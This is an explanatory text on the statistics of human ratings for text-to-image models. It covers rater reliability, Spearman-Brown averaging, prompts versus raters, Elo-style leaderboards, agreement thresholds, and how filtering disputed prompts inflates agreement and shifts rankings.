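Weighting raters by their accuracy can overrule a majority. Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time says an image has a defect, while two raters who are right 60% of the time say it has none. If the raters err independently, the probability of getting these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 when the image has a defect and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 when it has none. If a defect and no defect were equally likely beforehand, the probability of a defect is 0.144/(0.144 + 0.036), or 80%.

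The method assumes that raters' errors are independent given the correct answer, and that each rater has the same error rates on easy and hard images. It also needs enough answers from each rater to estimate those rates, and five images from a crowd worker aren't enough.

If raters share errors, the method can rate the less accurate raters above the more accurate ones. Suppose raters 1 and 2 read quickly and overlook the same spelling mistakes, so both are wrong on the same 30% of images. Rater 3 reads carefully and is always right. Raters 1 and 2 agree on every image, and each agrees with rater 3 on 70%. The equations above then estimate an accuracy of 100% for the two quick readers and 70% for the careful one, when the true figures are 70% and 100%. Testing the raters on a few dozen images with known answers would reveal the mistake.

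### Human agreement as a yardstick for automatic evaluators

Developers who test an automatic evaluator usually have no correct answers to check it against, so they measure how well it matches a consensus of people. To interpret the result, they also measure how well a single person matches the consensus. The comparison depends on how they calculate the human score, so a program that scores higher has not necessarily outperformed people.

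If the consensus includes the rater's own vote, the rater partly agrees with themselves, which raises the human score. Researchers can avoid this self-inclusion bias by comparing the rater with the consensus of the others, but that consensus rests on fewer people and is noisier. If the program is then scored against the full consensus, it has an easier target than the rater had.

In the following example, three raters are each right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and half of the right answers are "yes". When one rater is set aside and the other two differ, a coin toss decides their consensus.

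| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A rater with the majority of all three, own vote included | 91% | 0.82 |
| A rater with the consensus of the other two | 82% | 0.64 |
| A program with 90% accuracy, with the majority of all three | 88% | 0.76 |
| A program with 84% accuracy, with the majority of all three | 82% | 0.64 |

A program exactly as accurate as the raters scores below them if each rater's own vote counts toward the consensus used to score that rater, and above them if that vote is left out. Under leave-one-out scoring, a program that is right 84% of the time ties with raters who are right 90% of the time. Scoring the program against the same two-person consensus as the left-out rater would remove this advantage.

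Elfatairy and colleagues' negation benchmark has the same structure. An image counted as correct only if every required object and statement was right according to the majority of three raters. Individual raters reached a kappa of 0.656 against the other two. Against all three, the benchmark's own program, which detects objects and measures their positions, reached 0.720, and the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B reached 0.743. Both leads could come entirely from the easier target, which alone creates a gap of 0.12 between equally accurate raters and programs in the example above. The researchers caution that the human score is not an upper bound, and that scoring above it does not mean an evaluator is more reliable than a person.

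The benchmark's Fleiss' kappa of 0.72 is not comparable to the program's score of 0.720, because the kappa measures agreement among people on single statements, while the program's score is for whole images. Raters answered an average of 4.66 questions per image, and changing one answer can change the verdict on the whole image, so the leave-one-out score for people is higher for statements, at 0.709, than for images.

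*GenScale*, the September 2026 benchmark of relative object size, shows the effect of self-inclusion in real data. Nine raters judged 527 pairs of objects on a five-point scale from severely undersized to severely oversized. The researchers took the most common score as the consensus and compared it with individual raters and with an automatic judge based on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

| Compared with the consensus | Exact matches | Quadratic weighted kappa |
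|---|---|---|
| Average rater, own vote included | 65.1% | 0.754 |
| Average rater, own vote left out | 58.0% | 0.706 |
| Gemini judge | 63.4% | 0.820 |

Gemini matches the consensus exactly less often than the average rater does if the rater's own vote counts toward the consensus, but more often if that vote is left out. The leave-one-out figure is fairer here because a consensus of eight people is nearly as stable as a consensus of nine. Gemini has the higher weighted kappa either way, so when it missed the consensus, it tended to miss by less. The researchers had calibrated Gemini's instructions against these people's ratings, which may have improved its score. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same instructions with no tuning for either model, scored 0.775 and 0.764, also above the pooled human leave-one-out kappa of 0.727.

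These results show that the programs predict the consensus well, but not that they judge size more accurately than people, because the consensus can be wrong. If most people misjudge the size of distant objects in the same way, a program scores higher by copying the mistake than by judging correctly. In Sightengine's game, a perfect detector would have matched the majority of players on only 80% of the pictures.

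A low kappa with people does not prove that a program is inaccurate either. ProtoScore, an evaluator from the study that used the penguin and robin pairs, was trained on pairs of the same kind. It picked the correct image in 98% of the object pairs, compared with 54% for GPT-5, an older general-purpose model. Yet ProtoScore's kappa with the human majority was 0.18, and GPT-5's was 0.27. If these kappas compare two labels, "correct image" and "wrong image", the accuracy figures imply that ProtoScore agreed with the human majority on about 84% of pairs and GPT-5 on about 65%. ProtoScore and the people both chose the correct image so often that they would have agreed on 81% of pairs by chance, so ProtoScore's actual agreement was only slightly higher than chance.

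Researchers have to score both a program and people against an answer key to find out whether the program is more accurate. ProtoScore scored 98% on such a key and the human majority scored 82%, but ProtoScore's training pairs had passed the same filters as the test pairs, so it may have learned the filters' mistakes along with the right answers. On TIFA160, a separate set of images with human ratings, ProtoScore scored 68.4%, while VQAScore, an earlier automatic measure, scored 71.2%.

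## Ranking models when individual raters disagree

A ranking of models is based on averages over both the raters who judged each image and the images each model made. Both kinds of averaging reduce the effect of disagreement, but by different amounts and at different costs.

### The average rating of one image

Averaging k ratings leaves the differences between images as they were and divides the variance of the scatter within images by k. If single ratings have a reliability of r, then

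reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Spearman and Brown each published in 1910. A single-rating reliability of 0.19 becomes 0.57/1.38, or about 0.41, with three raters and 4.75/5.56, or about 0.85, with 25.

| Single rating | 3 raters | 6 raters | 13 raters | 25 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
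| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

A reliability of 0.41 means that if two separate panels of three raters scored the same images, their averages would correlate at about 0.41.

Wong and Paritosh call the reliability of an average or majority of k ratings k-rater reliability. They argue that people who work only with the averages should judge a dataset by this figure, because the reliability of single ratings understates how repeatable the averages are. They tested this on WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that 13 people had rated from 1 to 10 for similarity of meaning. They had the pairs rated again twice on Mechanical Turk, with 13 ratings per pair each time. From each repetition, they drew k ratings per pair and averaged them, then computed Krippendorff's alpha between the two sets of averages.

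Alpha was 0.574 for one rating and 0.940 for the average of 13, close to the 0.946 that the Spearman-Brown formula predicts from 0.574. The predictions also closely matched the measured values for up to 13 ratings when the researchers based them on only two ratings per pair from one repetition.

The formula is exact for the intraclass correlation and only approximate for alpha. In the strong set of four images, the ICC is 0.16 for a single rating and 0.37 for the average of three, as the formula predicts. Alpha for the same ratings is 0.14, and applying the formula to it gives 0.32. The gap is this wide because there are only four images, and it shrinks with more images.

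Majority votes on yes/no questions need a different calculation. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and yes is the right answer for half of the images. Kappa between two raters is 0.64, and the formula gives 0.84 for panels of three. But a majority of three is right 97.2% of the time, so two such majorities agree on 94.6% of images and their kappa is 0.89. Errors in real votes are rarely independent, and Wong and Paritosh know of no general formula for that case. They recommend repeating the study or, when each item has at least about 20 ratings, simulating repeats by resampling the ratings.

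Researchers can also use the formula to decide how many raters to hire. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of drawings by language models, set a target of 0.75 for the average. This requires

k = 3 × (1 − r) / r

rounded up, which is 13 raters for a single-rating reliability of 0.19. The researchers estimated r in a pilot with 30 drawings. Because so small a pilot gives an imprecise estimate, they used the lower bound, which called for 12 ratings of creativity per drawing. Their best estimate would have called for about seven.

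Averaged ratings can be highly reliable even when the question is badly worded, because averaging over more raters reduces the noise that the wording causes. Wong and Paritosh therefore advise reporting the reliability of individual ratings, to assess the rating process, and the reliability of the averages, to assess the data that people will use.

### From image averages to model scores

Three raters with a single-rating reliability of 0.19 can't reliably tell which of two images is better, but they may still be able to tell which of two models is better, because each model's score combines ratings of hundreds of images.

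Suppose two models each make one image for the same n prompts, and k raters score every image. The variance of the gap between the two models' average scores is

variance of the gap = 2 × (prompt-by-model variance + residual variance / k) / n

The prompt-by-model variance measures how far a model's scores on individual prompts differ from what its average and the prompts' difficulty would predict. For example, one model may be good at hands and bad at spelling. With one image per prompt, this variance also includes random variation between images the model could generate from the same prompt. The residual variance measures how much single ratings scatter around the score a very large panel would give. Prompt difficulty cancels out when the two models' scores are compared because both models are given the same prompts.

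Suppose the two standard deviations are 0.8 and 1.1 points on a 1 to 5 scale. With 200 prompts and three raters, the standard error of the gap is √(2 × (0.64 + 1.21/3)/200), or about 0.10. A lead is clear at the usual 95% level if it is about twice the standard error, so here it must be about 0.2 points.

| Prompts | Raters per image | Ratings per model | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
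| 200 | 3 | 600 | 0.102 |
| 200 | 6 | 1,200 | 0.092 |
| 400 | 3 | 1,200 | 0.072 |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 0.079 |
| 200 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.080 |

Doubling the number of prompts helps much more than doubling the number of raters, although both double the number of ratings. More prompts reduce both parts of the variance, but more raters reduce only the residual part. With these standard deviations, one rating on each of 600 prompts gives a slightly more precise estimate of the gap than an unlimited number of raters on 200 prompts.

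Agreement can't be measured with only one rating per image, though. A researcher with a fixed budget could collect single ratings for most images and several for a random subset, then use the subset to estimate agreement.

The same cause can lower agreement and make a ranking more precise. Suppose all prompts are equally hard and the two models are equally good on average, so that images differ only through the prompt-by-model part. If the standard deviation of that part is 0.8, single-rating reliability is 0.64/(0.64 + 1.21), or 0.35. If it is 0.4, reliability falls to 0.12, but the standard error with 200 prompts and three raters also falls, from 0.102 to 0.075. Reliability falls because the images are more alike and so harder to tell apart individually, and the standard error falls because each prompt gives a more typical sample of the model's work.

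### When a few raters supply most of the ratings

The formula above assumes that the errors in different ratings are independent. They aren't if a rater has a lasting preference for one model's style, because the preference affects every rating that person gives. With R raters who share the work equally, such preferences add

2 × preference variance / R

to the variance of the gap, however many prompts there are.

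Suppose these preferences have a standard deviation of 0.3 points per model. In the study with 200 prompts and three ratings per image, the standard error is 0.11 if 100 raters share the work. If the same three people rate everything, it is 0.27, and doubling the prompts to 400 reduces it only to 0.26.

A study with many raters is still exposed to personal preferences if a few of them supply most of the ratings. If two people supply 40% of the ratings each and 98 others share the rest, the study is about as exposed as one with three equal raters. This effective number of raters is 1 divided by the sum of each rater's squared share of the ratings, which here is 1/0.32, or 3.1.

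Limits on how much one person can rate are therefore useful. In their main study, Otani and colleagues limited each worker to 250 ratings. The 148 workers who rated the COCO images averaged about 101 ratings each, well under 1% of the total. On DrawBench, 40 workers averaged 60 each, so a worker who reached the limit would have supplied about a tenth of the data. Some workers' average scores were far from everyone else's, partly because they had by chance received better or worse images. After subtracting each image's mean score from its ratings, the researchers found fewer outlying workers and concluded that the remaining bias was not severe.

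The usual significance tests can miss this problem. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compared simulations that tracked each rater's behaviour across items with simulations that treated every rating as if it came from a new person. Tracking raters led to higher p-values, so some differences looked less certain. It also increased the number of raters needed. On one measure, the best number per item rose from 40 to 100 for DICES, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations. Those conversations are text and their ratings are unusually subjective, so the numbers don't carry over to images, but the effect should be in the same direction.

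### A clear winner despite an alpha of 0.19

The main experiment by Otani and colleagues is an early example from image generation. On DrawBench's 200 difficult prompts, three workers rated each image from four models, and alpha was only 0.13 for fidelity and 0.19 for alignment. The models' average scores were:

| Model | Fidelity | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 2.87 | 3.99 |
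| GLIDE | 2.67 | 3.41 |
| CogView2 | 2.27 | 3.29 |
| LAFITE | 1.82 | 3.35 |

On alignment, Stable Diffusion led GLIDE by 0.58 points. The researchers reported this gap as 0.64 standard deviations, which implies a standard error of about 0.09, so the lead was more than six standard errors. The other three models were within 0.12 points of one another, with no significant differences between them (p-values from 0.56 to 0.94).

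Fidelity had the lower alpha but gave the more complete ranking. The researchers' test, which corrects for comparing several models at once, found significant differences between five of the six pairs of models on fidelity but only three on alignment. The exception on fidelity was Stable Diffusion's 0.20 lead over GLIDE (p = 0.10). Alpha could not have predicted this, because whether a test can separate two models depends mainly on the gap between their scores and the number of prompts.

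With more prompts, smaller gaps became significant. On the 1,337 prompts of PartiPrompts, a difference of 0.10 points in alignment between LAFITE and GLIDE had a p-value of 0.04. On 1,000 COCO captions, the test found a significant difference between every pair of models on both questions. The images for these prompts differed too, so the number of prompts is not the only possible reason.

The ranking is now out of date. In late September 2026, Stable Diffusion 1.5, the next version of the winner, was last of the 165 models on the *Text to Image Leaderboard* run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

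### How many prompts and raters are enough

Otani and colleagues also tested how the number of prompts affected the stability of their results. They drew n of the 1,000 COCO captions at random, computed each model's scores on those captions, and repeated this 500 times for each n. With few prompts, the models' score ranges overlapped widely, so their order could change by chance.

Their paper gives two numbers for how many prompts this experiment shows are necessary. They ask for more than 100 when they describe the experiment, but in their survey of earlier papers they cite the same experiment as evidence that a stable ranking takes more than 500. They don't explain the difference.

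Both numbers are defensible because the number of prompts needed depends on how close the models' scores are. The closest pair on fidelity, GLIDE and CogView2, differed by 0.39 standard deviations. If the two models' scores vary independently, a random 100 prompts would put them in the wrong order about 0.3% of the time. The closest pair on alignment, LAFITE and CogView2, differed by 0.18 standard deviations, so under the same assumption 100 prompts would reverse their order about 10% of the time, and 500 prompts about 0.2% of the time. So 100 prompts are enough to rank these models on fidelity, but not on alignment.

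To test how the number of raters affects the results, the researchers collected 60 ratings each for 13 photographs and for 13 Stable Diffusion images made from the same captions. They drew m of the 60 ratings at random, computed how far Stable Diffusion was ahead of or behind the photographs, and again repeated this 500 times. Stable Diffusion sometimes beat the photographs on alignment when there were few ratings per image, but not when all 60 were used.

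The researchers made this test deliberately severe by picking captions on which three raters had disagreed in a pilot, and with only 13 prompts, rating errors don't average out much. With a residual standard deviation of 1.1 and three raters, those errors alone contribute 0.25 points to the standard error of the gap with 13 prompts, but only 0.06 points with 200. The test is a good argument against small studies, but it doesn't show that a study with hundreds of prompts needs dozens of raters.

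For studies with few ratings, Otani and colleagues recommend reporting the significance and size of each difference, and they suggest a gap of more than 0.5 points as a simple, conservative rule. In the worked example with 200 prompts, a 0.5-point gap would be about five standard errors, so researchers using the rule would dismiss many real differences. When they can compute the standard error of the gap, a better criterion is a gap at least twice that size.

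### Ranking stability in recent studies

Eldesokey and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models. Six raters scored images from Nano-Banana, Wan-2.5-preview, FLUX.2-dev and Z-Image-Turbo for 43 prompts, using formats suited to each skill. For each number of raters, they drew 50 random subsets, recomputed the models' scores, and correlated them with the scores from all six raters. With four raters, the rank correlation was above 0.8 for every skill. Scores for scenes and styles took more raters to stabilize than scores for relative comparisons.

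With only four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.8, so an average above 0.8 means the order changed by less than one such swap on average. But shared ratings inflate this correlation, because any four of the six raters also supply two thirds of the ratings behind the full scores. Two separate panels of four would probably match less well. The test also used the same 43 prompts throughout, so it doesn't measure how the order would change with other prompts.

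The order did differ from the one on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard. Averaged over all skills, Nano-Banana scored 0.908, Wan-2.5-preview 0.895, FLUX.2-dev 0.863 and Z-Image-Turbo 0.761. The leaderboard has FLUX.2-dev ahead of Nano-Banana, and Wan-2.5-preview third. It uses other prompts, and its raters make an overall choice instead of scoring skills that are then averaged, so neither order has to be wrong. A ranking that barely changes with fewer raters can still depend on the prompts and the questions.

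Resampling the prompts deals with part of this. The researcher uses the bootstrap again, but draws whole prompts, each with every model's images and ratings, and ranks the models anew for each resample. This shows how often each model comes first or how often one beats another.

Zhaoqianqian and colleagues tested the human ranking of nine models on images with a lot of text by drawing 20,000 resamples of the 50 prompts in each language. They compared the human ranking from each resample with the ranking from their automatic scores. The rank correlation was 0.983 in both languages, with a 95% interval from 0.950 to 0.983. With nine models, 0.983 means that two neighbours have swapped places, and 0.950 is equivalent to three such swaps. The human ranking therefore stayed close to the automatic one across samples of prompts, although alpha for single ratings was as low as 0.62. They did not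 resample the six students who gave the ratings, so the result doesn't show how other raters would have ranked the models.

A bootstrap can also show that a ranking is less certain than it looks. *Scalable Question-Centric Text-to-Image Evaluation* (2026), which scores images with sets of questions, drew 2,000 resamples of its prompts. This separated 68 of 78 pairs of models, but not the top two. FLUX.2-dev, which ranked first in the published results, came first in only 55.2% of the resamples, and ERNIE-Image came first in the other 44.8%.

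*From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* also obtained a precise result despite low agreement. Fleiss' kappa was 0.40 for aesthetics and 0.43 for consistency, but the study had 15 raters and 2,000 prompts. Resampling the prompts gave 95% intervals of about ±2.1 and ±2.4 percentage points.

As raters are added, the ranking of models usually stabilizes before their exact scores do. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) measured this for synthetic speech in Indian languages. About 100 raters were enough for a rank correlation of 0.95 with the final leaderboard when there were seven systems, and about 200 when there were five. The scores still had wide uncertainty intervals, and the researchers warned against giving much weight to small differences between systems ranked next to each other.

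### Turning choices into scores

Two models can be compared side by side by counting how often each one wins. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) reports Krippendorff's alpha for its raters, then combines their ratings into one verdict per concept, such as a kind of object, and counts the concepts each model won. A binomial test shows whether the result could easily have occurred by chance if both models were equally likely to win each concept. With 100 verdicts and no ties, a model needs at least 61 wins for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Adding raters makes each verdict more reliable, but getting more verdicts requires testing more concepts.

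Large leaderboards have too many models to compare every pair equally often, so they use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each model a score, and the difference between two scores determines how often one model should beat the other. On the Elo scale, borrowed from chess, the relation is

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of votes, and a lead of 400 means winning 91%. The scores are the ones that make the recorded votes most probable. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues describe them in *Chatbot Arena* as the coefficients of a logistic regression that predicts the winner.

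The model can also predict how two image generators would compare when raters have never judged them side by side. If A beats B in 60% of votes, its odds are 1.5 to 1. If B also beats C in 60% of votes, the model multiplies the odds and predicts that A beats C with odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. The prediction fails if C is good at exactly what A does badly, because the model gives each generator only one score for all prompts.

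Real models are better at some kinds of images than others. Arena, a site where users vote on the outputs of AI models, split its image leaderboard into categories in early 2026. Qwen-image-2512 was 13th overall but 6th for portraits, and Nano-banana-pro beat the overall leader, GPT-image-1.5, on 3D images. The overall order therefore depends on which prompts people submit.

Uneven numbers of votes also make ranking difficult. According to the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), researchers fitted several ranking systems to part of two sets of votes and tested how well the rankings predicted the remaining votes. Bradley-Terry was accurate only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. Glicko, a rating system from e-sports, was the most consistent when the numbers differed. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*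 (2026), states that reweighting keeps the site's scores unbiased however often it shows each model. But reweighting can't add information about a model with few votes.

#### Why disagreement rarely reverses a leaderboard

Random votes pull every win rate towards 50%, which narrows the gaps between models' scores. Suppose A would win 75% of careful votes against B, a lead of 191 points. If a fifth of voters click at random, A wins 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50% = 70% of all votes, and its lead shrinks to 147 points. A still leads, but detecting the smaller lead takes more votes.

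Arena saw the reverse effect when it removed about 15% of its image prompts, including requests for a video or a text-only résumé, which neither image could properly answer. The scores of strong models rose and those of weak models fell.

Telling close models apart takes a very large number of votes. Arena lists a model once its rating is stable, which takes at least 1,000 votes. If 1,000 independent votes split evenly between two models, the 95% interval for the win rate is about ±3 percentage points, or roughly ±22 points on the Elo scale. On Artificial Analysis' leaderboard in September 2026, GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst had 1195 points and GPT Image 2.5 Flare had 1189, with intervals of about ±9. A six-point lead corresponds to winning 50.9% of votes, and distinguishing that from 50% would take about 13,000 independent votes between the two models. Artificial Analysis gives both a possible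 rank of 1 to 2. On the November 29 art leaderboard of Arena (2026), the top model led by four points, which corresponds to winning 50.6% of votes.

#### Whether leaderboards can measure agreement

Arena's *How It Works* says that a user types a prompt, sees the outputs of two anonymous models and votes for one. Only that user judges the pair, and other users rarely happen to enter the same prompt. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* notes that prompts in released votes on text answers are "almost never reused across pairs". Agreement between raters therefore can't be computed from Arena's ordinary votes.

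Collecting only one vote per pair of images makes the ranking's scores more precise, because the votes can cover more prompts. But when model A beats model B in 60% of votes, nobody can tell whether raters disagree on most pairs or all prefer B on 40% of the prompts. In the second case, A's developer could try to improve A on those prompts.

Artificial Analysis' *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes a fixed set of prompts, refreshed every month, with one image per model and prompt. Screened evaluators vote on pairs of these images, so several people can judge the same pair. The company could compute agreement on any pair with several votes, but its methodology includes no agreement figure.

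Votes on the same pair are not independent, and neither are votes from the same person. Artificial Analysis treats every vote as independent and acknowledges that its intervals may be slightly too narrow as a result. Arena invites users in its *FAQ* to vote as often as they like, so a few enthusiasts could influence its rankings as much as the busiest raters influence a small study. Resampling whole voters or whole prompts, instead of single votes, would show how much this dependence matters.

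### Biases that all raters share

Averaging cancels only the errors that differ from rater to rater. Suppose two models follow their prompts equally well, but every rater scores one of them 0.3 points higher on alignment because its images are glossier. With 200 prompts and three raters, the standard error is 0.10, so the glossier model appears to lead by three standard errors. With 800 prompts it appears to lead by six, so the larger study makes the same wrong conclusion look more certain. Spearman-Brown and the bootstrap can't detect the problem, because new raters with the same bias would reproduce the result.

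If a study measures which images people like, a general taste for gloss is part of the answer. It is a bias only when the score is supposed to measure something else, such as alignment. The format of the question or answers can also push all raters in one direction, which is one reason different formats can produce different winners.

Anything that all the evaluators see can have a similar effect. Artificial Analysis shows its evaluators short hints about what to look for in each pair, such as the layout or the lighting. The hints help people judge complicated prompts, but they also influence how much weight everyone gives each aspect. A leaderboard with different hints could rank the same images differently, even if the evaluators within each leaderboard agreed well.

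A researcher who suspects a particular bias can sometimes correct for it. The Bradley-Terry model can include measurable features of the outputs alongside the models' identities, and Arena does this under the name "style control". For images, the regression could include the difference in colour saturation between the two images in each pair. It would then estimate how much saturation alone affects the vote and remove that effect from the models' scores. This works only for features the researcher has thought to measure. It can also remove too much, because a model that uses colour well may deserve some of the votes its colours win.

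The researcher could test this more directly by increasing the saturation of a random half of the images and having raters score all of them for alignment. Changing the saturation leaves the objects in the images the same, so for prompts that don't mention colour, how much higher the altered half scores on average would show how much the raters' liking for strong colours affects their alignment scores.

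## Agreement thresholds and the removal of disputed images

Researchers who report an agreement coefficient often describe it with a word such as "moderate" or "high". Many of these words come from a scale that the statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977:

| Kappa | Strength of agreement |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
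| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch called these divisions arbitrary and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists assessed patients for multiple sclerosis. Later researchers applied the labels to all kinds of data, and the threshold near 0.6 became a condition of publication in many fields, according to Wong and colleagues.

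Klaus Krippendorff's stricter rule comes from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and broadcasts. His textbook advises researchers to rely on variables with an alpha of at least 0.8, and to draw only tentative conclusions from variables between 0.667 and 0.8. One reason was practical. He observed that researchers often can't find a relationship between two coded variables when their reliability is below about 0.7. Random error shrinks a correlation:

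observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

If the true correlation is 0.5, researchers will observe about 0.40 when both measures have a reliability of 0.8, 0.33 when both are at 0.667, and 0.20 when both are at 0.4. Krippendorff argued that the acceptable level of reliability depends on how harmful a wrong conclusion would be, and called for a threshold well above 0.8 when lives depend on the result.

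Both rules are usually applied to single ratings, but many image studies use only averages across raters. If single ratings have a reliability of 0.4, far below the 0.667 threshold, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.67 by the Spearman-Brown formula.

### For and against a fixed bar

A shared scale gives readers a rough idea of what an agreement coefficient means. According to a handbook from AgreeStat, a statistics site, researchers with long experience of kappa have found the Landis-Koch scale useful. Setting a threshold before collecting ratings also stops researchers from deciding afterwards that whatever agreement they got was good enough.

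An agreement threshold can also catch careless work. In the pilot by Otani and colleagues, the least filtered crowd workers had an alpha of 0.11 for fidelity, which would fail any of the usual thresholds. But the best group reached only 0.53, so its ratings would also have failed Krippendorff's rule.

Wong and colleagues oppose a fixed agreement threshold, but they also worry about what researchers do without one. No chance-corrected coefficient was ever reported for three of the most cited datasets in machine learning: SQuAD (reading comprehension), ImageNet (labelled photographs) and Freebase (facts). Researchers have instead used percent agreement or accuracy against a consensus, which Wong and colleagues consider dangerous substitutes.

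They argue against the bar because the data have changed. The old standards suited two graduate students who followed detailed guidelines on a balanced set of examples. Crowd workers differ much more in culture and training, and many of their tasks are subjective. Wong and colleagues cite coefficients of 0.2 to 0.4 for judgements of toxic comments and 0.3 to 0.5 for user preferences. For emotions in faces, more than 80% of the coefficients were below 0.6. A strict bar at 0.6 would rule out most research on these questions, however carefully the raters worked.

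Unbalanced answers make a fixed bar harder to reach. The table shows how often two raters with the same yes rate must agree to reach three common cut-offs for kappa:

| Share of yes answers | Needed for 0.61 | Needed for 0.667 | Needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80.5% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| 10% | 93.0% | 94.0% | 96.4% |
| 2% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 99.2% |

When 2% of answers are yes, raters who disagree on 2 images in 100 fail even the lowest of these bars.

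The guide *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* concludes that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the ratings. A company that removes individual images based on one rater's judgment needs far higher agreement than a researcher who averages thousands of ratings to compare two models. Wong and colleagues propose replacing fixed agreement thresholds with the cross-replication method, which compares a study with a repeat of the same study.

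### What image researchers call high

Papers on generated images use the words loosely, and often more generously than either rule allows:

| Ratings | Coefficient | Researchers' description | Landis and Koch | Krippendorff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiles and colleagues, SDXL on the skill set, 1 to 5 scale | Alpha 0.56 | High | Moderate | Too low |
| Fu and colleagues, COCO-T2I prompts, 1 to 5 scale | Alpha 0.69 | High | Substantial | Tentative conclusions only |
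| Fu and colleagues, GenAI-Bench prompts, 1 to 5 scale | Alpha 0.51 | High | Moderate | Too low |
| Fu and colleagues, GenAI-Bench prompts, yes/no | AC1 0.56 | Moderate to substantial | Moderate | Not applicable |

Wiles and colleagues counted every alpha above 0.5 as high. They described their side-by-side values, some as low as 0.39, as lower but still far above chance. Saying that agreement is above chance is a much weaker claim than saying it is high, because in a large study even an alpha of 0.1 can be clearly above chance.

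The last two rows describe the same people rating the same images, but the lower coefficient has the more favorable description. The AC1 values also obscure a difference between the two prompt sets. By majority vote, 48.6% of the COCO-T2I images and 69.7% of the GenAI-Bench images contained a violation. If individual answers split in the same proportions, the AC1 values of 0.60 and 0.56 would correspond to Fleiss' kappas of about 0.60 and 0.39. Individual answers are probably more evenly split than majority verdicts, so the second kappa may be somewhat higher. Still, a gap of 0.05 in AC1 could correspond to a gap of 0.1 to 0.2 in kappa, enough to change the description from "moderate" to "fair".

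Even alpha values are hard to compare across image sets, because alpha falls when the images are close in quality. Changing only the distance function raises alpha for the mixed set of four images from 0.20 ("slight") to 0.80 ("substantial").

### How filtering raises agreement

Some researchers set an agreement threshold for individual images or prompts and discard those that fall below it. As with the pairs selected by Hu and colleagues, this filtering raises agreement by itself. It can also change the study's result.

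Suppose three raters compare models A and B on 100 prompts. On 50 clear prompts, 90% of people prefer A's image. On 50 close prompts, 60% prefer B's. The researcher then drops every prompt on which the three raters are not unanimous. The expected results are:

| | All prompts | Unanimous prompts only |
|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 100 | About 50 |
| Share that are clear prompts | 50% | 72% |
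| Agreement between two of the three raters | 67% | 100% |
| Prompts that A wins by majority | 66% | 79% |
| Chance that a new rater agrees with the verdict | 70% | 80% |

The filter removes most of the prompts on which B does better, because the votes on those prompts are close. So A's lead grows, although neither the images nor people's preferences have changed.

On a rating scale, removing disputed images can raise alpha in two ways. It lowers the observed disagreement. If raters disagree most about middling images, as reviewers did about middling grant proposals, it also leaves mainly very good and very bad images, which increases the disagreement expected by chance.

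The dropped images may be the most useful for comparing current models. Annotators easily agree on images of a red apple because nearly every model draws one correctly, but for the same reason those images can't show which model is better.

### Reliable prompts

Wiles and colleagues selected what they called reliable prompts in four steps:

1. For each of the four models and three single-image formats, measure how much the ratings for each prompt vary.
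2. Find the most disputed prompt for that model and format, and keep the prompts with less than half as much disagreement.
3. Keep only the prompts that pass for all twelve combinations of model and format.
4. Remove cases in which every rating on the 1 to 5 scale was "unsure".

This left 531 of about 1,000 resampled prompts and 725 of about 1,000 in the skill set.

Each test is fairly lenient. If the most disputed prompt received scores of 1, 1 and 5, a prompt with scores of 1, 3 and 4 would pass. The overall filter is strict because a prompt must pass all twelve tests. If each test independently removed a random 5% of prompts, only 54% would remain. The cut-off also depends on the most disputed prompt, so one extreme case can make the test easier for all the others to pass.

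Wiles and colleagues checked the selection on side-by-side comparisons, which they had not used to select the prompts. Average alpha rose from 0.45 to 0.47 on the resampled prompts and from 0.49 to 0.54 on the skill set. This is a fairer test than recalculating alpha for the formats used for selection, where alpha is almost guaranteed to rise. The gains are small given that the filter removed nearly half of one set and over a quarter of the other. One reason may be that a clear prompt can still produce two equally good images.

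The filter also reduced the conflicts between formats. All four formats agreed on the reliable prompts in the skill set, but on the reliable resampled prompts, the yes/no questions still often gave a different result from the other formats. When the researchers combined the two reliable sets, most formats agreed on every pair of models.

Some of this improvement may come from having fewer prompts. With 531 prompts instead of 1,000, the standard error is about 37% larger if the ratings vary as much as before. Fewer differences are then significant, so two formats are less likely to give significant results in opposite directions. Comparing the filtered set with random sets of 531 prompts would show how much of the change comes from the filter.

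The researchers acknowledged that the remaining prompts may be easier, but they still treated the majority result from the reliable prompts as the correct ranking of the models when they tested automatic measures. That choice would favor a measure that does well on clear prompts but poorly on difficult ones.

The best defence of such a filter is that a vague prompt doesn't measure how well a model follows instructions. If people can't agree on what "a futuristic sculpture" should look like, we learn little about the model from a low alignment score. Wiles and colleagues also suggested that colours and shapes can be hard to generate but easy to judge, in which case agreement need not mean that a prompt is easy for the model.

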